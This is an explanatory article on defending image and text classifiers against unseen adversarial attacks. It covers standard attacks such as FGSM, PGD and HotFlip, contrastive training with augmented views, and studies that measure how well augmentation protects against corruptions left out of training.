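# Contrastive training on augmented images and text as a defence against attacks a classifier has not seen

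## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and what counts as unseen

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A small, deliberate change to an input can make such a network give the wrong answer. Contrastive training on augmented data is one proposed defence. Developers make altered copies of each training input, such as a blurred photograph or a misspelt sentence, and train the network to represent the copies alike. They hope the network will then also withstand alterations it was not trained on.

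Operators of content filters have a use for such a defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list spam filters, ad-blockers and detectors of not-safe-for-work images among the systems that people have a motive to fool. Attackers also change their methods. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, point to online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Even a defender who trains a filter on every known attack cannot list the ones that will come later.

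### From input to label

A neural network receives its input as numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and text is a series of codes for characters or words. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns these numbers into a vector called the input's representation. A smaller part then turns the representation into one score per class, called a logit. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020), this smaller part is a single linear layer, so each logit is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The softmax function rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest value.

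Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. Training uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead, to find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

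### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier err, without changing the input's true class. Researchers had demonstrated such examples against simple spam filters by 2004, and Szegedy and colleagues reported them for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the network changed its answer. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces three such images: the clean panda, the perturbation, and the sum of the two, which the network labels a gibbon.

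Text can't be changed by such small degrees, since a letter is either altered or not, but changing one letter can be enough to mislead a classifier. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news items by topic. It labelled one item "World" with 57% confidence. After they changed a single character, it labelled the same item "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

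### Random distortions and optimised attacks

A typing error and a HotFlip edit may look the same on the page, but they arise differently. A random distortion, such as camera noise, blur or a typing error, arises independently of the model. An optimised attack is found by searching for the change that most damages the model's answer. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes the search in HotFlip. The attacker uses one forward and one backward pass through the network to estimate how much each possible character swap would raise the loss, then picks the swap with the largest estimated increase. To make several edits, the attacker keeps a shortlist of the most damaging sequences of edits and extends each in turn.

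Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the search makes such a difference. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n input values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker may move each value by at most ε. Moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, with an expected effect of zero. If the weights are of equal size, random moves typically shift the score by about ε × m × √n. For the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, the attacker's changes therefore move the score about 55 times as far as equally visible random noise.

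The same gap makes random testing unreliable for finding worst cases. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for it.

Not every real attacker optimises, however. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a study of a commercial phishing page detector. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring. These edits are deliberate, but the resulting inputs are far more like randomly distorted images than like the panda example. A filter that withstood only such edits would still be of some use.

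### Norms and budgets

Without a limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make, and usually measure it by a norm of the difference between the original input and the altered one:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value;
- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes;
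- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for small images is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this limit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

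A change can be small in one norm and large in another. If all 3,072 values in an image move by 8/255, the change measures 0.031 in ℓ∞, about 1.7 in ℓ2 and about 96 in ℓ1. If one value goes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, the change measures 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the first change but not the second, while an ℓ1 budget of 10 allows only the second. Training only on changes within one budget therefore misses some that the other allows.

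Norms only roughly approximate the condition that matters, which is that the true class should not change. Shifting a photograph sideways by a pixel can exceed all three budgets, though no viewer would notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats badly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against even these will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. For text, the budget is commonly a number of edited characters or words, and the edits must also preserve the meaning.

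### Four standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, keeps only the sign for each value, and moves every value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort, usually from a random starting point. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the result back to the nearest permitted point.

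*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, which is zero or below exactly when the classifier outputs the chosen label. It searches over the constant to keep the change small.

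*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks for checking claims of robustness. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third (FAB) also uses gradients, and the fourth (Square Attack) only queries the model. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, and an image counts towards it only if all four attacks fail on it. The set needs no tuning for a new defence, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test.

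### What the attacker knows

FGSM, PGD and C&W need the gradient, so the attacker must have access to the network's weights. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the system, including any defence in place. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. A partial-knowledge or gray-box attacker falls between the two, and may know the network's design but not its weights, or its weights but not its training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds practical limits on how many queries the attacker may send, how much computing power is available, and how long the attack may take.

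Black-box attackers are weaker, but they can still estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns, and recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. They can also train a substitute model and use adversarial examples made for it against the original, because an adversarial example for one network often fools another. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model. A defence that withstands this attacker also withstands those who know less. If it is tested only against less informed attackers, it may succeed because they lack information about the model.

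### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks can fail on a classifier that isn't robust if its logits are very large. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's logits by 1,000. The classifier still gives the same answer to every input, because the largest logit is still the largest. But the probability of the correct class now rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to exactly 0 and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition, and the attack began to work when they divided its logits by a constant.

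Gradient masking occurs when gradient-based attacks fail to find errors that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace it to several causes, including steps with no usable derivative and random changes to the input at test time. It misleads the defender more than it hinders a determined attacker, who can switch to another loss function or to an attack that only queries the classifier.

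### Adversarial training

The most established defence puts optimised attacks into the training itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance every δ within 8/255 in ℓ∞. The attacker's inner maximisation finds the δ that raises the loss most, and the defender's outer minimisation chooses weights that keep even that worst loss low. In practice the developer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch. Because the network changes after every update, the attacks have to be regenerated each time, which takes a lot of computation. The method also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

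Augmentation also trains on altered inputs, but it applies random changes from a fixed set and doesn't search for the ones that most increase the model's loss. In adversarial training, a low inner maximum means the model is protected against everything in S, but it gives no assurance about anything outside S.

### Four senses of "unseen"

Kang and colleagues call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and it leaves the true class unchanged. Researchers using that definition and similar ones have counted quite different things as new.

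Sometimes an attack uses a new algorithm but keeps the same budget. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε and then attacked them with PGD at the same ε. The networks had adapted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded every time. In both cases, a better search found harmful inputs that already existed within the budget. Failure against a new algorithm therefore shows that earlier tests overestimated the model's robustness, whereas a change of budget, norm or distortion type tests the model on inputs that its defence never covered.

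An attack with a larger budget uses the same norm but allows larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy held against attacks up to that budget but dropped sharply just beyond it.

The same network kept good accuracy under PGD attacks bounded in ℓ2, a norm not used in its training, even at sizes where the distortion might confuse a person, although it had failed when the attack budget was raised slightly. The ℓ2 result deserves some caution because it rests on one attack algorithm. Athalye and colleagues, citing later attacks, judge that training on ℓ∞ examples alone gives only limited robustness under other measures of distance.

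A new type of distortion departs furthest from the training, since it may not fit any norm budget. Kang and colleagues took a network adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks and warped its test images as if they were printed on rubber. The network appeared well defended against slight warping but lost that protection when the warping was stronger, so testing only slight warping would have made the defence look successful. A new distortion can also be either random or optimised against the model. When Kang and colleagues added snow to photographs in both ways, heavy random snow reduced classifiers' accuracy less than lighter, optimised snow did.

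## How pairs of augmented views train a classifier

Contrastive training uses two altered copies of each input, called views. It pulls the representations of the two views together and pushes those of different inputs apart. The method needs no class labels because the two views are already known to come from the same input. Training on signals from the data itself, without human labels, is called self-supervised learning.

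### One training step

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out a version called SimCLR, on which many later defences build. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of N images at random.
2. It alters each image twice, with fresh random settings each time, which makes 2N views. SimCLR crops the image and resizes the crop, distorts the colours and applies blur.
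3. The encoder f turns each view x̃ into a representation h = f(x̃).
4. A small extra network g, the projection head, turns h into a shorter vector z = g(h). In SimCLR's standard set-up, h has 2,048 entries and z has 128.
5. The program computes the cosine similarity of every two vectors z. This is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
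6. It computes the loss from these similarities.
7. It changes the weights of f and g slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and draws the next batch.

After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. But the head is useful during training. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers built on h were over ten percentage points more accurate when they trained with the head than when they applied the loss directly to h.

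### The loss

For two views i and j of the same input, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where k runs over all 2N views except i. View i is the anchor, view j is its positive, and the other 2(N − 1) views are its negatives. The function sim is the cosine similarity, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the developer chooses. The fraction is a softmax over similarities, so it gives the positive's share of the total, between 0 and 1. The loss for the whole batch is the average of ℓ over all 2N anchors.

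This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss applied to the task of identifying which of the other 2N − 1 views came from the same input as the anchor. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced a loss of this form under the name InfoNCE, which is now commonly used for SimCLR's version too.

### An example with two emails

Suppose a spam filter trains on a batch of two emails, A and B. Altering each email twice gives four views: A1, A2, B1 and B2. With A1 as the anchor, A2 is the positive, and B1 and B2 are the negatives. Say A2, B1 and B2 have similarities to A1 of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing each similarity by a temperature of 0.5 and exponentiating gives exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(0.4) = 1.49, which add up to 8.76. A2's share is 6.05/8.76, or 69%, and the loss for A1 is −log 0.69, about 0.37.

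Now suppose a typo in A2 lowers A2's similarity to A1 to 0.4. A2's share falls to 45% and the loss rises to about 0.80. The gradient of the loss with respect to the positive's similarity is −(1 − share)/τ, where share is the positive's share. For a negative's similarity, the gradient is that negative's share divided by τ.

| View compared with A1 | Similarity | Share | Gradient | Similarity with typo | Share with typo | Gradient with typo |
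|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 (positive) | 0.9 | 69% | −0.62 | 0.4 | 45% | −1.10 |
| B1 (negative) | 0.1 | 14% | 0.28 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.49 |
| B2 (negative) | 0.2 | 17% | 0.34 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.60 |

A negative gradient means that raising the similarity lowers the loss. The update therefore pulls A1 and A2 together, about 1.8 times as strongly as it would without the typo, and pushes A1 away from B1 and B2. It moves these vectors only by changing the weights of the encoder and the projection head. Since the same weights process every email, a change that makes the network less sensitive to this typo may also make it less sensitive to similar typos in other emails.

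### Temperature and batch size

A low temperature magnifies differences between similarities. In the example, the push away from B2 is 1.2 times as strong as the push away from B1. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be 2.7 times as strong, so training would concentrate on the negatives most easily confused with the anchor. The loss without the typo would also drop to about 0.001, so training would have almost nothing to correct.

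Chen and colleagues compared four temperatures on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A linear classifier on the finished encoder was right 64.4% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, against 59.7% at 0.05, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. When they replaced cosine similarity with a plain dot product, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors, the network matched views more accurately but the classifier's accuracy fell to about 57%. Better matching therefore doesn't reliably indicate a better representation.

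Batch size determines the number of negatives. A batch of two inputs gives each anchor two negatives, and a batch of 8,192 gives it 16,382. Chen and colleagues found that larger batches produced clearly better encoders after 100 passes through the data, but the advantage shrank or disappeared with longer training, which also exposes each image to more negatives.

### Alignment and uniformity

The loss is the negative logarithm of a fraction, so it can be split into a numerator term and a denominator term. In the email example without the typo, the numerator term is −0.9/0.5 = −1.8 and the denominator term is log 8.76 = 2.17, for a total loss of 0.37. The numerator term falls as the positive pair moves closer together, and the denominator term falls as the anchor moves away from everything else.

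Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave these two tendencies names and measures. They scale every vector to length one, so that all of them lie on a sphere. Alignment is the average distance between positive pairs, for instance

average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over positive pairs (x, x′).

Uniformity measures how evenly the vectors spread over the sphere:

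log of the average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over independently drawn x and y.

Lower values are better for both. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the first part of the loss reaches its minimum exactly when both views of every input get identical vectors. The second part reaches its minimum when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, if an encoder can do that.

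An encoder can be perfectly aligned and still useless to a classifier, because it could give every input the same vector. When Wang and Isola weighted alignment far above uniformity, their encoders collapsed in this way. They also took an encoder trained with the contrastive loss at a poorly chosen temperature and continued training it on alignment or uniformity alone. The measure they trained on improved, but the other measure and the classification accuracy got worse. Training on both raised accuracy.

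### False negatives

The push for uniformity ignores classes. If emails A and B are both spam, the loss still separates them, although a spam filter should treat them alike. Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) call such a pair a false negative in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, because the loss treats two inputs of the same class as a negative pair. In their example, the loss draws a crop of a dog's head towards a crop of the same dog's fur and pushes it away from similar fur on another dog. Training then discards features the two dogs share, and it converges more slowly because the attraction and repulsion conflict.

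With C classes of equal size, about one negative in C is false. ImageNet has so many classes that each anchor in a batch of 4,096 images has only about 8 false negatives among 8,190. Huynh and colleagues guessed which negatives were false from their similarity to further views of the anchor. Leaving these negatives out of the loss still raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.4%, and treating them as positives raised it to 68.2%. In a balanced problem with two classes, such as hateful and harmless posts, about half of all negatives would be false. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, also blame false negatives for weaker resistance to optimised attacks.

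Contrastive training groups many images by class even without labels. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) attributes this to overlap between strongly altered images. A tight crop of one cat can look much like a tight crop of another. Training also pulls each crop's representation towards those of other views of the same photograph, so the two cats end up with similar representations. The same overlap can group images from different classes. Some CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes contain plain black or white areas, and a crop of such an area is identical whatever the rest of the photograph shows.

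### Using the class labels

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed false negatives by using the labels. In their loss, every other view with the anchor's label is a positive:

L(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of these positives, |P(i)| is their number, p runs over the set, and k again runs over all views except i. If emails A and B are both spam, then A2, B1 and B2 are all positives for A1. With the original similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is about 1.37, and it falls as B1 and B2 move closer to A1.

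Khosla and colleagues take the logarithm for each positive and then average the results. When they averaged first and then took the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 78.7% to 67.4%.

### From encoder to classifier

An encoder pretrained on pairs with the contrastive loss does not output classes, so one way to obtain a classifier is to add a classification layer afterwards. In linear evaluation, the developer freezes the encoder and trains only a linear layer on labelled examples, so the accuracy shows how well the encoder's features already separate the classes. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet this way after SimCLR pretraining. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, which matched a standard-width ResNet-50 trained entirely on labelled images.

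In fine-tuning, the developer continues to train all the weights on labelled data. This helps most when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet, the wide SimCLR network had the right class among its five best guesses 85.8% of the time, against 48.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same labels. But fine-tuning with only cross-entropy on unaltered inputs has a drawback for robustness, because the loss no longer trains the encoder to represent altered copies alike.

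The other way is to train the classifier and the contrastive objective together, with a loss such as

L = cross-entropy + λ × contrastive loss

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The pressure to align views then continues while the network learns its classes. In their hateful-meme classifier, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *HateProof*, add one contrastive loss for the image and one for the text. With either approach the views can be random alterations, or developers can include optimised attacks among them, as Kim and colleagues do.

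### Comparison with plain augmentation

Plain augmentation trains on the same altered inputs but uses only cross-entropy. It trains the classifier to label a misspelt spam email as spam, but never compares the email with its correctly spelt copy. Once the classifier gives both copies a high probability of being spam, the cross-entropy loss is small and barely changes the model, even if the copies' representations differ a good deal. The contrastive term keeps drawing the two representations together. This might help the classifier withstand further distortion, or it might not affect its predictions, if the remaining differences lie in directions that the classification layer ignores.

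To measure the effect of the contrastive term, a developer needs a control run with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged, including the network, its starting weights, the random alterations, the number of altered copies per update, the number of updates, and the use of cross-entropy on every copy. Any difference in results beyond the variation between repeated runs then comes from the contrastive term. A comparison with a network trained on unaltered data cannot separate the effect of the term from that of the augmentation, and Aggarwal and colleagues report no variant trained with augmentation alone.

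Khosla and colleagues came closer to such a control when they compared their supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy on ImageNet. Their method uses two views of each image, which doubles the effective batch, so they also doubled the batch for cross-entropy, which reached 77.5% accuracy. In a separate test, they trained with cross-entropy for up to 1,400 passes and reached 77.0%. The contrastive network reached 78.7%, so neither extra data per update nor longer training accounts for the gain. However, the gain is about one percentage point and was measured on unaltered photographs.

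Using the same augmentation for both methods can still favour one of them. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the colour distortion in steps, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. A fair test of robustness would therefore compare the two methods with the same alterations and also include a run of plain augmentation at its best strength.

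### Why the effect might reach unseen attacks

An encoder that gives a sharp photograph and a blurred copy the same representation can't depend on fine texture, because blur destroys it. It has to use something that survives blurring, such as the object's outline. Outlines also survive many changes that were not part of training, such as heavy compression of the image file, so a classifier built on this encoder should withstand those changes too.

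Theory supports part of this. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the error of a linear classifier on top of a contrastively trained encoder. The bound falls as alignment improves, as the alterations bring inputs of the same class closer together, and as the class centres move further apart. It applies to data altered in the same way as the training data, and carries over to other data only to the extent that they resemble the altered data. In the paper's example, an encoder trained on grey digits recoloured at random should cope with red digits, however far red is from grey in pixel values. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise treats InfoNCE, in the limit of many negatives, as a way of fitting the encoder to the process that generates positive pairs.

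The step from blur to compression has no such support, and an encoder may match views in ways the developer did not intend. Chen and colleagues found that different crops of one photograph usually share similar colours, so a network trained on crops alone can match them by colour and learn little about shape. Such a network would be well aligned on crops but would fail if someone changed the colours. Chen and colleagues added colour distortion to prevent this, but that approach works only for shortcuts the developer knows about.

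The projection head further weakens the argument. Chen and colleagues included random noise among the training alterations, then trained small networks to tell noisy images from clean ones. The networks were right 59.6% of the time when given the projected vector z, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 99.5% of the time when given the representation h. The loss had made z largely insensitive to noise, but the final classifier takes h as its input, and the noise was still easy to detect there. The classification layer may learn to ignore the noise, but the contrastive loss does not ensure that it will.

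Even within the sampled family of alterations, the loss limits only the average squared distance between positive pairs. Suppose that 99 of every 100 pairs have a squared distance of 0.02 and one has a squared distance of 1.2, as far apart as A1 and A2 after the typo. The average is still 0.032. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small average does not guarantee similar error rates across alterations. In their example, the class depends only on a point's first coordinate, and the augmentation multiplies the second coordinate by a random number. For any alignment loss above zero, however small, some encoder achieves that loss but has clearly different error rates for two particular multipliers.

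One method makes several views of each input and trains on the two that are least alike. With six views per image, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.1%, and on a randomly cropped version from 83.2% to 87.2%. A control that used several views but averaged over all pairs did about as well as ordinary SimCLR, so the gain came from training on the least similar pair. All the altered test sets used operations already in the training augmentation, and the linear classifier was trained on the altered data too. The experiment is therefore evidence of better coverage of the augmentations used in training, but it doesn't test any others.

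The alignment loss is an average over the augmentations sampled in training, so it can be low even when a rarely sampled change is badly aligned. An attacker who optimises the attack can choose that change. A change outside the augmentation family doesn't count towards this average, so the loss could be zero even if that change moved every input into the wrong class.

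## Image augmentations and the distortions they protect against

A property that differs between the two views of a photograph cannot help the network match them. The augmentations therefore determine which properties the network learns to ignore.

### What each augmentation changes

The last column of the table shows how often each augmentation is usually applied in MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, according to *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and Yu, 2023).

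| Augmentation | Change to the image | Cue that becomes unreliable | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and resize | Cuts out a random rectangle and scales it to full size | Position and size of the object, presence of any one part | All |
| Horizontal flip | Swaps left and right | Direction the object faces | 50% |
| Colour jitter | Shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Exact colours and lighting | 80% |
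| Greyscale | Removes hue and saturation, keeps lightness | Colour of any kind | 20% |
| Gaussian blur | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours | Fine texture and sharp edges | 50% |
| Random noise | Adds a separate random amount to each pixel | Exact pixel values and fine texture | Not used |

At these frequencies, exactly one view is grey in 32% of pairs, so the network can't match those pairs by hue. About 8% of views get no jitter, greyscale or blur and differ from the original only by the crop and perhaps a flip. The exact frequencies matter little. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the frequency of colour jitter from 80% to 70% and then 60%, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet changed from 77.5% to 77.8% and then 77.7%.

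Chen and colleagues also tried noise and rotation for SimCLR but left them out of the final method. They found that no single augmentation was enough to produce a good representation. Adding blur to full-strength colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 63.2% to 64.5% but lowered a supervised network's from 75.7% to 75.4%.

Training on altered colours weakens a network's dependence on colour but doesn't remove it. In *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023), turning the test images grey lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 4.4% from 87.8%, and a supervised network's by 5.4% from 95.2%, so the supervised network was still more accurate on grey images. The paper also finds that SimCLR's representations depend more on colour and less on shape than the supervised network's do.

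A network can lose much of its accuracy on a distortion that its training augmentations left out. *Distortion-Disentangled Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports tests of SimSiam, a method that aligns two views of an image without pushing other images away. With one set of training augmentations, accuracy on colour-jittered photographs fell from 90.8% to 42.3% when the photographs were also rotated by up to 90 degrees. With another set, it fell only from 88.5% to 86.6%, presumably because that set included rotations. The second network was about two percentage points less accurate on upright images.

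### Benchmarks of common corruptions

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published standard tests for distorted images, among them CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They took the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and the validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: motion, defocus, zoom and glass blur;
- weather: brightness, fog, frost and snow;
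- digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic warping.

These are all random distortions, not optimised attacks. Researchers still use both benchmarks, as *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) shows. Training on clean photographs exposes a network to few of these corruptions, but augmentation makes it less clear which of them are new to the network.

### Measuring the distance between augmentations and corruptions

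Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) ran the main test of whether augmentation protects against distortions left out of training, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained their networks with the ordinary classification loss, so the results concern augmentation without contrastive training.

The first experiment used motion blur, the streaking that a moving camera causes, which none of the training augmentations contained. Networks trained with geometric transforms, such as shifting or rotating the image, still did far better on motion-blurred CIFAR-10 images than a network trained on clean images. Networks trained with colour transforms showed no gain. The training procedure overlaid several transformed copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a slightly shifted photograph look much like motion blur.

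To test this explanation more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only default augmentation and used its last hidden layer, f̂, to describe images. They then described a transform t by the average change it makes to that layer:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms. The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the closest transform in a large sample A from the scheme:

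MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

Here c is a random instance of one corruption. Mintun and colleagues averaged over 100 images and 100 instances of the corruption, and searched 100,000 transforms to find the closest one.

Suppose the layer has only two values, and a corruption shifts them by (4, 0) on average. An augmentation scheme produces four transforms, with shifts of (4, 1), (−4, 1), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Their average is (0, 0.5), about 4 units from the corruption's shift. The minimal sample distance is only 1, because it measures the distance to the closest transform, (4, 1), and ignores the other three, which are much farther away.

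Mintun and colleagues chose the minimal sample distance because a network can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise, and so did the minimal sample distance. The distance between the averages grew steadily as the share of impulse noise shrank, so it predicted the error poorly.

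### The 512 augmentation schemes

For the main experiment, Mintun and colleagues used nine common transforms. Five are geometric (horizontal and vertical shear, horizontal and vertical shift, and rotation) and four change colour values (solarise, equalise, autocontrast and posterise). None is identical to a corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Including or leaving out each transform gives 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and compared the network's error on every corruption with the scheme's minimal sample distance to that corruption.

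Mintun and colleagues measured the relation between distance and error by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the schemes by distance and by error gives the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and was 0.68 for fog and 0.65 for snow. The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). They suggest that their measure represents brightness badly because brightness already varies a lot between photographs. Using a different network to describe the images gave much the same pattern.

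Individual transforms helped against the distortions they visibly resemble. Solarising puts bright pixels into an image, as impulse noise does. Schemes that included solarising came much closer to impulse noise and had lower error on it, but came no closer to motion blur. Horizontal shifts helped with motion blur but not with impulse noise.

A correlation across schemes could have other causes, but Mintun and colleagues also varied the similarity directly. They drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, an augmentation method that layers several altered copies of an image, and sorted them by distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Compared with training on all of AugMix, training on the most distant transforms raised error by about five percentage points, while training on only about 100 of the closest lowered it by about one at most. So a developer who adds edits aimed at new distortions should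 lose little protection against the old ones.

### New corruptions chosen to be dissimilar

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble none of the training augmentations. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and, for each dataset, kept the ten least similar to those in the existing benchmark, creating the test sets CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄. They set the severities so that a network trained with default augmentation made about as many errors as on the existing benchmark, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how other augmentations performed.

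The table gives error rates in percent. Each gain is the reduction in error compared with default augmentation on the same test set. AutoAugment is a set of edits found by automated search, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. DeepAugment alters an image's internal representation in a network.

| Dataset and augmentation | Error on C | Error on C̄ | Gain on C | Gain on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
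| CIFAR-10, default | 27.0 | 27.1 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, default | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet, AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

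Every method lost part of its gain on the new sets. Patch Gaussian, whose edits are all of one kind, lost the most, with its gain on ImageNet falling from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix, which uses a wider range of edits, kept more than half. The default networks did equally well on the old and new sets, so the losses are not just a result of harder images. Mintun and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Their errors ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher on the new set than on the old one.

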